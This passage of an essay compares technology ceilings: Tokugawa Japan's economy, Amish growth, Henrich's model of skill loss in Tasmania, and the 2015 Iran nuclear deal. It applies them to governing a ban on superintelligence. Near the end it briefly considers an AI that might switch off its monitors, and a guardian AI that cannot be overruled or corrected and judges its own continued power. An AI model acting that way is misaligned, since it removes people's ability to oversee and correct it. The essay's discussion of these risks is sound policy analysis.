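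Japan's shoguns restricted guns and most foreign contact for more than two centuries, and the economy still grew. *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2018) estimates population and income per head over that period and compares the incomes with Britain's. The incomes are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices. On this scale, bare subsistence is about $400 a year.

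| Year | Japan's population | Share in towns of 10,000 or more | Income per head, Japan | Income per head, Britain | Japan as a share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 17.0 million | 6.4% | $667 | $1,077 | 62% |
| 1721 | 31.3 million | 12.6% | $675 | $1,605 | 42% |
| 1804 | 30.7 million | 12.8% | $828 | $2,080 | 40% |
| 1846 | 32.2 million | 12.3% | $903 | $2,997 | 30% |
| 1874 | 34.5 million | 10.4% | $1,011 | $4,191 | 24% |

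From 1600 to 1721 Japan's population grew by 84 percent while income per head hardly changed. This was an improvement on the period before about 1280, when incomes had tended to fall whenever the population grew. From 1721 to 1846 the population stayed roughly level, partly because of famines in the 1780s and 1830s. Income per head rose by about a third in that period, compared with 87 percent in Britain.

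Nobody in Tokugawa Japan measured national income, so Bassino and colleagues had to reconstruct it. For farm output, they used official surveys that valued land by how much rice it could produce. They filled the gap between the surveys of the 1640s and the 1870s partly with records of land improvement projects. They checked the results against wages and rice prices, assuming that a labourer whose wage bought 10 percent more rice would eat about 5 percent more food.

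They had no comparable records for manufacturing and services, so they estimated both from town size and population density, using the pattern they found in 45 prefectures between 1874 and 1909. This assumes that a crowded district in 1750 had about as much industry, relative to its farming, as an equally crowded district in 1874.

The researchers estimate the average margin of error for the Tokugawa figures at 10 percent in either direction, based on judgement rather than statistical calculation. With that margin, income per head was at most $743 in 1721 and at least $813 in 1846, so there was some growth between those years. It is unclear from these figures whether incomes rose or fell between 1600 and 1721. Britain's lead is much too large to be an error, since even the most favourable figure puts Japan at a third of the British level in 1846.

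The estimated growth after 1721 also depends almost entirely on the farming figures. Towns and population density barely changed between 1721 and 1846, so the method gives manufacturing and services nearly the same share of the economy in both years. If villagers took up more spinning or brewing without their districts becoming more crowded, the estimates would miss it, and incomes may have grown faster than the table shows.

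### Growth through trade and specialisation

People can become richer without inventing anything if they specialize in what they do best and trade more. Suppose two villages, one in a valley and one in the hills, each need 100 sacks of rice and 100 rolls of cloth a year. The valley village can grow a sack of rice with one day's work but needs three days to weave a roll of cloth. The hill village needs three days for the rice and one for the cloth. If they don't trade, each village must work 400 days a year. If the valley village grows all the rice and the hill village weaves all the cloth, each works only 200.

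Seventeenth-century Japan grew largely through trade and crafts. The samurai had to live in castle towns, and merchants and craftsmen moved there to supply them. The country also got a unified currency, standard weights and measures, a national road system and better coastal shipping. Bassino and colleagues estimate that farm output per head fell by about 13 percent between 1600 and 1721, and that growth in trade and crafts made up for it. The currency, measures and roads were improvements in institutions and public works, which the restrictions on guns did not prevent.

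However, the two villages can halve their work only once. They might gain a little more from a better road or from trading with a third village, but each gain will tend to be smaller than the last, because people make the most profitable exchanges first. To keep growing at the same rate, they need new technology, such as a loom that weaves a roll in an hour.

Japanese farming saw few such improvements between 1721 and 1846. Output rose by 37 percent, but farmers were also cultivating 31 percent more land, so the yield from a given area rose by only about 5 percent in 125 years. Because Japan is mountainous, farmers could not keep adding land indefinitely.

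Japan reopened to Western trade between 1846 and 1874, and its manufacturing seems to have grown about three times as fast in those years as between 1804 and 1846. Bassino and colleagues think the reopening was the most likely reason. But they had direct records for 1874 and inferred the earlier figures from towns and population density, so part of the increase may come from the change of method.

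### Foreign books and Japanese mathematics

Knowledge grew too, although the shoguns restricted it more directly than income. By the 1860s, according to common estimates, 40 to 50 percent of boys and 10 to 15 percent of girls were getting some schooling. Japanese mathematicians also developed their own tradition. Seki Takakazu described determinants, a tool for solving sets of equations, at about the same time as Leibniz in Europe. Enthusiasts painted geometry problems on wooden tablets and hung them in shrines and temples. But Japanese mathematicians rarely applied their work to physics or engineering, where mathematics did most to change European industry.

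The shogunate had banned imported books that might spread Christianity, including many on European science. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban and let in Chinese translations of nonreligious Western works. Interest in Dutch books grew over the following decades. In 1771 the physician Sugita Genpaku took a Dutch anatomy book to the dissection of an executed criminal and saw that its drawings matched the body, while the traditional Chinese charts didn't. He and his colleagues published a translation in 1774.

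Japanese doctors could have made the same discovery without foreign help by dissecting more bodies and trusting what they saw, but it was much quicker to read a book by people who had already done so. Learning from others' work in this way is one of the main benefits a restricted society gets from having less restricted neighbours, and Japan could do it as soon as the rule changed.

### Whether the restrictions held Japan back

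Japan's restrictions may not explain Britain's growing lead, since other countries without a policy of seclusion did no better. In the estimates that Bassino and colleagues collect, Italian income per head was $1,224 in 1600 and $1,306 in 1850. Indian income per head fell from $682 to $556 over the same period. Japanese income per head was slightly below India's in 1600 and more than 50% above it in 1850. Britain was the unusual case, and a country could fail to keep up with it for many reasons.

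Japan's restrictions were also only partial. Dutch and Chinese merchants went on trading at Nagasaki, and the gun rules didn't apply to ploughs or looms. The shoguns enforced a long peace as well, which probably helped trade. Historians can't measure how much the restrictions held back development, because no other country had the same peace, land and government but open ports.

The rapid growth after 1868 doesn't settle the question either. The new government opened the country to foreign techniques, but it also replaced much of the old political system, and Bassino and colleagues do not claim that Japan would have industrialised without those reforms. The Tokugawa evidence does count against the claim that any society with serious restrictions must stagnate, but we can infer little from it about how much faster Japan would have grown without the restrictions.

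### The growth of the Amish

The Amish population has grown much faster than Tokugawa Japan's did. Elizabethtown College estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017. Holmes's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* gives 177,910 for 2000 and about 5,000 for 1900. Over the past year the Amish founded 43 new settlements and closed none.

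The college says that the population doubles about every 20 years. At the growth rate from 2000 to 2026, it would double in about 21 years, and at the rate since 2017, in about 22 years. In the latest year it grew by about 10,245 people, and at that rate doubling would take 28 years. But a single year's change is unreliable, because the college pieces its estimates together from directories, newsletters and local informants.

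In *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, Donnermeyer (2015) complains that writers often quote a doubling time without giving its source, and that some estimates count church districts instead of people. The two can grow at very different rates, as in the year to June 2026, when the number of districts rose by 5.5 percent and the estimated population by only 2.5 percent. Still, *How Do I Count Thee?* measures settlements, households, districts and ordained men separately, and puts most of the doubling times within a few years of 20.

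Almost all the growth comes from families that have five or more children on average, most of whom stay in the community. This growth shows that a community can keep strict limits for generations without dying out. But it isn't much evidence of development in any other sense, because a population can double every 20 years while its members live as their grandparents did.

The range of jobs held by Amish men around Geauga County widened, and some Amish people are inventors, but much of their ingenuity goes into adapting machines that other people designed. An Amish mechanic who converts a drill to compressed air, for example, starts with one made in an ordinary factory.

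The Old Order also forbid their members to attend high school or college, so they cannot train their own doctors or electrical engineers. Their limits mostly restrict what they use, while outsiders carry on the research. They also rely on outsiders for land to expand. They found new settlements partly to get affordable farmland and a suitable local economy and government. A group that doubled every 20 years and could not buy more land would soon need to have fewer children or find other work.

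The Amish would describe the purpose of development differently. According to Elizabethtown College, they regard respect for limits as a source of community, belonging and identity, and some find more dignity and security in restraint than in endless choice. Mill might have agreed with part of this, though he would have disliked how far they restrict education. No one has a scale for comparing the moral progress of the Amish with that of their neighbours. A man whose church harvested his corn while he was in hospital would probably rate the Amish highly, but a woman who had wanted to be a chemist might not.

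### How an isolated group might lose skills

A society under a ceiling could also go backwards. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich models mathematically how a small, isolated group might lose skills.

Suppose every young person in a group tries to copy the best maker of fishing nets. Most of them do worse than the expert, because some details are hard to notice or remember. A few do better, through luck or a successful experiment. In a large group, somebody will probably surpass the old expert by a good margin, and the next generation will copy that person. In a small group, perhaps nobody will, and the next generation has to learn from someone slightly worse. If this keeps happening, people eventually make poor nets or none.

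In the model, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, β is how widely the learners' results vary, and N is the number of learners. The natural logarithm of N, written ln N, grows ever more slowly as N increases. The constant 0.577 comes from the curve Henrich uses to describe how well people copy, which is roughly bell-shaped with a long tail of unusually good results.

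A large α lowers the average, while a large β raises it. Varied results help, even though many of them are mistakes, because learners in the next generation ignore the bad nets and copy the best one, and a wider spread gives them a better net to copy.

The two parts of the formula cancel out, and the skill holds steady, when the number of learners, N, equals e raised to the power of (α/β − 0.577). Maintaining the skill takes about 80 learners if α is 5 times β, about 1,670 if it is 8 times β, and about 4,550 if it is 9 times β. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7, so a small group can keep its simple skills but lose its hardest ones.

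Henrich applies the model to Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds of others, including boomerangs, several kinds of net and multi-pronged spears. Tasmanians had once made bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years or so.

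About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans came. Henrich estimates that about 800 of them would have been learners of any one skill, leaving out children and the old and assuming that men and women learned different skills. With that many learners, the model implies that people would lose any skill for which α is more than about 7.3 times β. If α were 8 times β, a group of 4,000 learners would slowly get better at the skill, while a group of 800 would slowly get worse. Simpler skills could keep improving in the smaller group, and Tasmanian stone tools seem to have become somewhat finer.

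The number of learners can include people in other groups, as long as the groups meet often enough to learn from each other. Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who hunted similar animals in a harsher climate. The Fuegians had bows, harpoons, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia, numbered about 5,500 but had little contact with the mainland, and their tools for getting food were about as simple as the Tasmanians'.

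Henrich thinks his model explains why useful skills didn't come back. Clever Tasmanians might have reinvented a bone-working technique several times, but too few people would have copied it well enough for it to last.

### Objections to the model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the history. They note that children in small societies seem to learn mainly from their parents. If children learned only from their parents, or copied whatever most people did, group size would have no effect on skill.

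Henrich had partly addressed this objection in his original paper. If people copy their parents most of the time and the best expert only some of the time, skill changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed to maintain it stays the same. The objection therefore holds if people never seek out the best expert, but is much weaker if they sometimes do. Vaesen and colleagues think the evidence better supports learning first from a parent and then from someone chosen more or less at random. In that case, group size matters only within a certain range.

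They also argue that people can make up for a shortage of gifted learners by practising more, and that a group needn't abandon a skill when it declines. People who used to catch 100 fish a day with nets and now catch 90 might keep the nets because they have fewer people to feed or can trade for the rest of their food.

Their criticism of the Tasmanian case is more damaging. They say bone points are the only kind of object Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they are easy to make. A person breaks a long bone and rubs the broken end on something rough. Tasmanians went on to make things that were harder to learn to make, such as woven baskets, waterproof shelters, shell necklaces and seaworthy bark canoes. They also passed on long stories, songs and dances. If they could still learn all this, a shortage of skilled teachers probably wasn't why they gave up bone points.

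The two sides disagree about some of the facts. Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts of limited use. He also writes that Tasmanians lost "or never developed" warm clothing and fishing equipment, which is a weaker claim than that they lost them. He admits that even the loss of fishing is uncertain, because another archaeologist has suggested that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

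Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that tested whether larger groups have more complex tools while allowing for at least one other possible cause. Two, covering 10 societies in Oceania and 45 small farming or herding societies elsewhere, found that larger groups do. The other six did not, and most of those found that tool complexity was linked to how risky the environment was. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the work and ignored much of the evidence, and the critics then published their own reply.

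Tasmania now looks like a poor example of Henrich's theory, because there are too few clear cases of loss. The general idea that isolation can hurt a small group is more plausible and doesn't depend on his formula. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) point out in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* that if useful inventions are rare, a small isolated society will have few inventors. A village of 200 people also can't spare someone to work only as a heart surgeon, and even Vaesen and colleagues accept that larger societies usually have more specialists, who can spend their lives on a difficult craft.

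The model is also about people who learn by watching others. Settlers with books, videos and precise machine tools should copy skills more accurately than people without writing, which would lower α and let a smaller group keep harder skills. But a modern factory needs many specialists, each with some skills that are hard to write down, so a few thousand people might keep every manual for making computer chips and still be unable to run a chip factory.

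A large population doesn't guarantee improvement. Tokugawa Japan had tens of millions of people, but its gun designs hardly changed because few people wanted better guns. Henrich's model assumes that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, so it doesn't cover cases like this. A ceiling that removes people's reasons to improve a technology can stop its progress even in a very large society.

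### Which ceilings leave room for development

A worldwide ban on superintelligence that restricted little else would leave billions of people in contact with one another. They could still trade, cure diseases, change their governments and argue about ethics. Some of that would be slower than with a helpful superintelligence, but nothing in the history of Japan or the Amish suggests that it would stop. The main danger is that the ban might widen to cover most work on computers or the brain, which many other fields depend on.

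A ban can also weaken fields close to the forbidden one. If governments stopped most research on training AI, fewer people would learn the skills involved, and some of those skills might disappear. This would make it harder to break the ban in secret, but it would also leave fewer people able to tell whether the technology had become safe.

A general cap would freeze all technology at its present level, but economies could still grow for a while. Most of the world's people don't yet have the best existing hospitals, seeds or power stations, so poor countries could become much richer by adopting what rich countries already use. Once they had caught up, growth would depend on trade and specialisation, and would probably slow as it did in the two villages. Population could keep growing only as long as there was enough land and food. People might still improve their laws and morals, as Mill hoped,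 but they could no longer expect to gain time for this through new machines.

Sealing a society off does the most harm when the society is small. The main version of KH's galaxy might have enough settlers for this not to matter, since humanity has invented a great deal without ever having outsiders to learn from. The variant in which people design separate galaxies and invite their friends is riskier. By Henrich's formula, a hundred settlers who all counted as learners would lose any skill for which α was more than about 5.2 times β. If they doubled their numbers every 20 years, as the Amish do, they would pass 1,670 after about 80 years and 4,550 after about 110. They would need good books and machines to keep their hardest skills through the first century, and they could not relearn a lost skill from outsiders.

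A partial ceiling with open borders is the easiest to live under, because people can pick up what outsiders have learned whenever they change their minds. Japanese doctors did this after 1720, and Amish churches still do it. A worldwide ceiling would remove that option. It would also rule out the kind of comparison with outsiders that alarmed the Japanese in 1853, so people could only guess how much they were missing.

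## Who sets a ceiling and who may change it

Authority over a technology ceiling divides into proposing, deciding, interpreting, enforcing and revising it. If a town bans fireworks, for example, residents might propose the ban and the council pass it. A judge may have to decide whether a sparkler is a firework, the police confiscate the rockets, and a later council may repeal the ban. The shogun Yoshimune used the power to revise when he relaxed his government's ban on Western books in the eighteenth century, which allowed Japanese scholars to learn from them.

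| | Amish district | AI Nanny | KH's galaxy | 2025 superintelligence statement | 2015 Iran nuclear deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Members who try something new, and their ministers | Whoever designs the Nanny | Whoever launches the AI | The Future of Life Institute and the signatories | Iran and seven negotiating partners |
| Deciding | Members, with equal votes | One group acting alone, or the most powerful governments | Whoever launches the AI; each person decides only whether to move | Not stated | The same parties, with the UN Security Council's endorsement |
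| Interpreting | Members and ministers | The Nanny, after listening to thoughtful people | The enforcing AI | Not stated | Inspectors report facts; a commission of the parties hears disputes |
| Enforcing | The congregation | The Nanny | The enforcing AI | Not stated | The other parties, through sanctions |
| Revising | Members, at reviews twice a year | Nobody, but the Nanny must hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Nobody, though some variants have an end date | Ends with scientific consensus and public support; no judge named | Fixed end dates; ministers by consensus |

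An Amish congregation holds nearly all these powers, so its authority is about as concentrated as a guardian's. That authority is less dangerous because the members who use it also live with the results, and a member who loses a vote can join another church.

Goertzel's Nanny and the enforcer in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* would both interpret the rules they enforced, so they could change what a limit prohibits without changing its wording. If the galaxy's enforcer decided after 500 years that memory implants counted as AI, people would lose their implants under the original ban. The town's police would have a similar power if they could rule that candles were fireworks, but the residents could complain to the council.

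The superintelligence statement is only one sentence long, so it understandably leaves most of the powers unassigned. The Iran deal's negotiators assigned all of them in detail, and what happened afterwards gives some idea of how well such arrangements work between unequal parties.

### The limits Iran accepted in 2015

Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, depending largely on how much of it is the lighter isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent. Centrifuges, which spin fast to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones, can enrich it to the 3 to 5 percent that most power stations use or the roughly 90 percent that suits a bomb. Most of the work comes early in this process. For every 100 atoms of uranium-235, natural uranium contains about 14,000 heavier atoms. About 2,600 of them remain at 3.67 percent enrichment, 67 at 60 percent, and 11 at 90 percent.

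In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or stockpile more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. Its earlier stockpile was about 10,000 kg, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015). Iran also had to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds to 6,104, of which only 5,060 could enrich uranium. If Iran broke the agreement, these limits meant it would have needed at least a year to make enough material for a bomb.

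Further rules covered research and plutonium, the other usual material for bombs. Iran could test only certain advanced centrifuges, and it had to fill the openings in the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would monitor every stage, from the mills that process uranium ore to the workshops that make centrifuge parts. In return, the UN and the European Union would end most of their nuclear sanctions, and the United States would stop applying its own.

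The limits had different end dates. The cap on centrifuges would last 10 years, and the caps on enrichment and the stockpile would last 15. Inspectors would watch centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium mills for 25. Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date.

The parties also agreed on an unusual way to punish a serious breach, known as "snapback". A party with a complaint had to take it first to a joint commission, and after about five weeks could take it to the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia and China can normally veto new sanctions, but here a veto could only help bring the old ones back. Iran declared that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so using snapback would probably end the limits it was meant to protect.

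The nuclear deal with Iran describes Iran's measures as "voluntary". Iran did bargain over them and could stop complying, which people under a guardian could not do. But it was bargaining to escape sanctions, and five of the governments it negotiated with had nuclear weapons. Ordinary Iranians also had little say, because their unelected supreme leader could overrule the president and parliament. The deal therefore falls somewhere between an imposed ceiling and a chosen restraint.

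### How the bargain broke down

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and announced that U.S. sanctions would return. Iran argued that the remaining parties were doing too little to preserve the benefits it had bargained for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). From July 2019, inspectors found that Iran was exceeding some limits, and in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, as Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

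On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the campaign. The 12 days of bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

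The United States had tried to use snapback in August 2020, but the remaining parties replied that it had lost the right when it left the deal. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it on 28 August 2025. They had offered to postpone the deadline for snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* quotes their complaint that Iran "did not engage seriously", while Iran's foreign minister said Iran had made good proposals of its own. Only four members of the Security Council voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

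Three weeks later, on 18 October, the council would have stopped considering Iran's nuclear programme and snapback would have expired. China, Iran and Russia maintain that both happened. They argue that the three European governments had no right to use snapback because they had broken their own promises and skipped part of the dispute procedure. The council was still arguing about this in September 2026.

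If the European governments are right, the old resolutions now require Iran to suspend all enrichment with no end date, which is a stricter limit than the one it negotiated. Iran holds that those resolutions lapsed in 2025. The detailed dispute procedure did not settle this, because the parties disagree about whether anyone followed it correctly.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April. In June, American officials read journalists the draft of a new memorandum, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium. The Associated Press reported in *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) that the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The agreement soon fell apart in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. By 1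 December talks had been deadlocked for months, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

Since June 2025, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power station. They don't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or what has become of the 440 kg of uranium. Iran has told the IAEA that inspections can't resume while the United States threatens to attack, as JNS reports in *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Inspectors could once check the ceiling in detail, but now nobody can, and whether it still exists in law is disputed.

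### Expiry dates and unequal partners

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that nearly all the restrictions in the proposed nuclear deal with Iran would expire in about a decade whatever Iran did. He thought they should last at least until Iran stopped threatening its neighbours, in effect replacing a date with a condition. Defenders of the deal could answer that Iran probably wouldn't have accepted a limit that its opponents could extend forever by saying it still behaved badly.

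The limits didn't last long enough to settle that argument. The enrichment limits took effect in January 2016 and would have run until January 2031, but Iran kept to them for only about three and a half years, including 14 months after the United States left the agreement.

The European governments would have lost their strongest means of pressure if they had let the snapback deadline pass, so they triggered snapback even though most of Iran's enrichment plants were already in ruins. Without a deadline, they might have waited to see whether inspectors could return. If a limit has an end date, its supporters have a reason to act before then, even if waiting would otherwise be wiser.

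The deal was also weak because its strongest member could leave with little harm to itself. The Obama administration had promised not to reimpose the sanctions, but the next administration reimposed them. Iran had no comparable leverage over the United States. It could respond only by breaking its own limits, which gave its opponents a reason to punish it further.

Either side could reverse its concessions, but Iran would take longer. A president can restore sanctions with a signature, while a country that has filled a reactor core with concrete and given up most of its uranium needs years to recover. Iran kept some ability to reverse course because its surplus centrifuges went into monitored storage rather than being scrapped. The memorandum of June 2026 had a similar imbalance. Iran's foreign minister later asked what a deal was worth if it could collapse within months, according to Báo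 Mới's *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ', Mỹ cảnh báo về vũ khí*.

The nuclear deal's failure doesn't mean that every negotiated ceiling will fail, since Iran and the United States had been enemies for decades and the deal covered only one of their disputes. But a small country that joined a treaty on AI and moved its chips into monitored buildings would face the same problem if the United States or China left. People under a guardian would have even less to bargain with than Iran, which could respond to a broken promise by enriching more uranium.

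### Binding one's successors

In November 2026 Trump promised a "permanent" agreement with Iran that no later president could overturn, according to The Standard's *Trump vows permanent nuclear deal with Iran after 'ultimate regime change'*. He had overturned his predecessor's agreement, and his successors might well do the same to his. Even Senate approval of a treaty wouldn't prevent this. In 2002 George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved 30 years earlier.

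People who want a permanent ceiling on AI face the same difficulty, and some have a respectable reason for limiting what later people can do. The political theorist Jon Elster examined that reason in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He gives up a later choice because he knows he will choose badly. Elster suggested that a society could do something similar with a constitution. People might likewise ban superintelligence now because they expect to be tempted later, perhaps when a rival country seems to be getting ahead or when their own parents are dying.

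In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster came to doubt that constitutions are a form of self-binding. He took up a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. People who write constitutions often want to bind their opponents, or people not yet born. Elster also doubted that a constitution could hold a society as ropes hold a sailor, because nothing outside the society enforces it. A guardian would answer the second doubt, since it could hold a society to its decision by force, but it would make the first more serious, because the founders' successors couldn't escape.

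Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, develops a related objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Citizens who later want to lift a ban may be thinking clearly, whereas Ulysses knows the song will disturb his judgement. Waldron imagines someone torn between faith and doubt who settles on faith, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. When her doubts return, she asks for the key back. If the friend refuses, he takes one side in an argument she is still having with herself.

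In a society, the people who set a ceiling and the people later bound by it are different. Suppose 60 percent of voters approve a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sixty years later, most of them are dead, and 70 percent of voters want to lift the ban. Hardly anyone in this new majority agreed to the ban, which an earlier majority imposed on them.

Waldron adds that a rope works without anyone's judgment, whereas a constitution needs somebody to decide what it means in each new case. That job usually goes to judges, who also disagree and settle their disagreements by voting. People who adopt a constitution are therefore giving someone else the power to decide for them. With a guardian, they would be giving it to a machine they couldn't outvote or replace.

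Waldron wrote mainly about constitutional rights, and a society can change its mind about those more than once. But a later majority that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would bind everyone after it far more tightly than any ban could. This is a good reason to make a ban hard to lift, but not impossible, since later people may know things the founders didn't. Norway's constitution answers some of Waldron's worry by giving voters time to reconsider an amendment without letting one generation bind all the others. A proposed amendment has to wait until after the next election, and then needs the votes of two-thirds of parliament.

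Thomas Jefferson wanted each generation to choose its own laws. He wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19. He thought the power to repeal laws was no substitute for this, because representation was unequal, factions took over legislatures, and bribery corrupted them. If a law expired automatically, its supporters would have to pass it again, instead of its opponents having to overcome these obstacles to repeal it.

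Madison replied in February 1790 that a government gains respect with age and would lose that respect if people kept reconsidering whether it should exist. He expected that whenever a law was about to expire, those who benefited from it would fight those who wanted it gone. He also argued that one generation pays for things that help the next, and can fairly expect the next to share the debts. He thought that people who left a law in place gave it their tacit consent.

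Madison was right about the danger of a gap. If a ban on superintelligence lapsed even briefly, someone might build it before a vote could restore the ban. People could keep much of what Jefferson wanted by requiring a vote every 19 years and leaving the ban in force unless it was voted down. Madison's argument about tacit consent offers little support for a permanent guardian, because people who can't repeal a law don't show that they accept it by leaving it in place.

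Jefferson's figure of 19 years also depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to exactly 80 and the population stayed level, half the adults over 21 would be dead after about 30 years. Goertzel's Nanny is supposed to help end involuntary death, so most of the people who had approved it might still be alive 200 years later. This would not be a case of the dead binding the living, but younger people who disagreed might have to wait a very long time to outvote them.

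### Judging a danger that nobody may test

Jefferson's system would work best if people could judge old laws by their effects. They mostly can't do this with a ban on superintelligence, because a successful ban would be followed by no disaster whether or not it was needed. Suppose people start out thinking that superintelligence is equally likely to be deadly or harmless. If nobody builds one for a century, they will see no disaster in either case, so they should still think the odds are even, though they may feel calmer or more impatient.

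The ban forbids the most direct experiment, which is to test stronger AI systems. People could still study weaker systems and work on the theory, and either might produce good evidence. But a weak system may behave well only because it can't do much harm. If an AI has never been able to switch off its monitors, its behavior doesn't show what it would do if it could. Testing stronger systems would provide better evidence but would also be more dangerous.

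Nuclear inspectors in Iran have an easier problem than inspectors of superintelligence would. They can measure uranium without setting off a bomb, so they mainly need access to the buildings. Even with access to every laboratory on Earth, inspectors couldn't be sure whether a superintelligence that nobody had built would be safe.

A guardian might understand the danger behind a technology ceiling better than anyone, but if it decided whether that danger had passed, it would also be deciding whether its own power was still justified. Courts don't let people judge their own cases, largely because people favour themselves. A guardian with no self-interest could still be wrong. If it overestimated the danger, it would forbid the experiments that might correct the estimate, and the mistake could last as long as the guardian did.

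It is also hard to explain why people should believe what the guardian tells them. If they have good reason to trust it, then somebody has already built a safe superintelligence, and one of the main reasons for the ban is weaker. If they don't, its opinion of the danger is weak evidence. A defender can reply that one success doesn't make the next attempt safe. That is a reasonable argument for banning careless attempts, but it doesn't explain why the guardian should refuse forever to help people make a careful one.

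The Iran deal divided some of these jobs among different bodies. The IAEA reported what it found, but governments decided how to respond, and the agency had no power to extend the limits. A human council could similarly make the final decision on a guardian's findings. It could catch mistakes that people can understand once they are explained. For harder ones, it would have to rely on the guardian, or on a second AI that might share the guardian's errors.

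### How each revision rule fails

A revision rule sets out how and when people can raise, lower or end a ceiling. It could depend on a fixed date, a stated condition, the joint consent of several parties, or a guardian's discretion, each of which can fail in a different way.

If a ban ends on a fixed date, nobody has to judge whether the danger is over, but the ban may end too soon. If nobody had built a safe successor to Goertzel's Nanny by the end of its 200 years, the Nanny would have to hand the world to an unsafe one or break its instructions. The instructions also don't specify who would choose the successor. The danger might instead end early, leaving people under a ban they no longer need. A fixed date does make a ban easier to write because, as KH points out, the definition of AI then has to make sense for only 100 or 1,000 years. But an ambitious company would also know exactly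 when to be ready, and could legally collect chips and train staff for years, then start work the morning after the ban ended.

A limit with a stated condition for lifting it can last as long as the danger does, provided people can tell when the condition has been met. The superintelligence statement requires a broad scientific consensus, so the decision depends heavily on who counts as a scientist. A panel of AI company employees might agree too soon, while a panel of people who had spent their careers warning about AI might never agree. The condition may also be impossible to meet if only the forbidden machine can provide the decisive evidence.

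The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal dealt with a similar problem by combining a condition with a date. Some remaining European sanctions were to end when the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, or after eight years, whichever came first. The date kept a cautious or hostile judge from postponing the relief forever. For superintelligence, it would be safer to wait for whichever came later, but then people could again be stuck with a condition that nobody could meet.

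Joint consent gives each party a veto, which can block both reckless changes and sensible ones. Suppose raising a limit is a good idea, and each government independently has an 80 percent chance of recognising this. Two governments will both agree 64 percent of the time, but ten will all agree only about 11 percent of the time. If the idea is bad, and each government has a 20 percent chance of approving it by mistake, two will both approve it 4 percent of the time and ten almost never will. Real governments influence one another, so the true numbers would be less extreme, but adding vetoes would still make both good and bad changes less likely to pass.

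A veto can also make a limit on training compute too weak. Under the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, either the United States or China could refuse to lower the limit as algorithms improved. If either did, the treaty would gradually permit more powerful AI without anyone voting for that. Requiring joint consent also does little to stop a party from leaving. Iran and its partners were supposed to review their deal every two years and decide by consensus, but this gave the others no way to keep the United States in.

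A guardian with discretion avoids most of these problems. It can respond to new evidence within seconds, and no government can block it or withdraw from it. But its failures would be the hardest to notice. Everyone can see when a date passes, when scientists disagree or when a government uses its veto. People under a guardian can't tell a wise refusal to lift a ban from a mistaken one, and they can't overrule the guardian even if they correctly guess that it is wrong.

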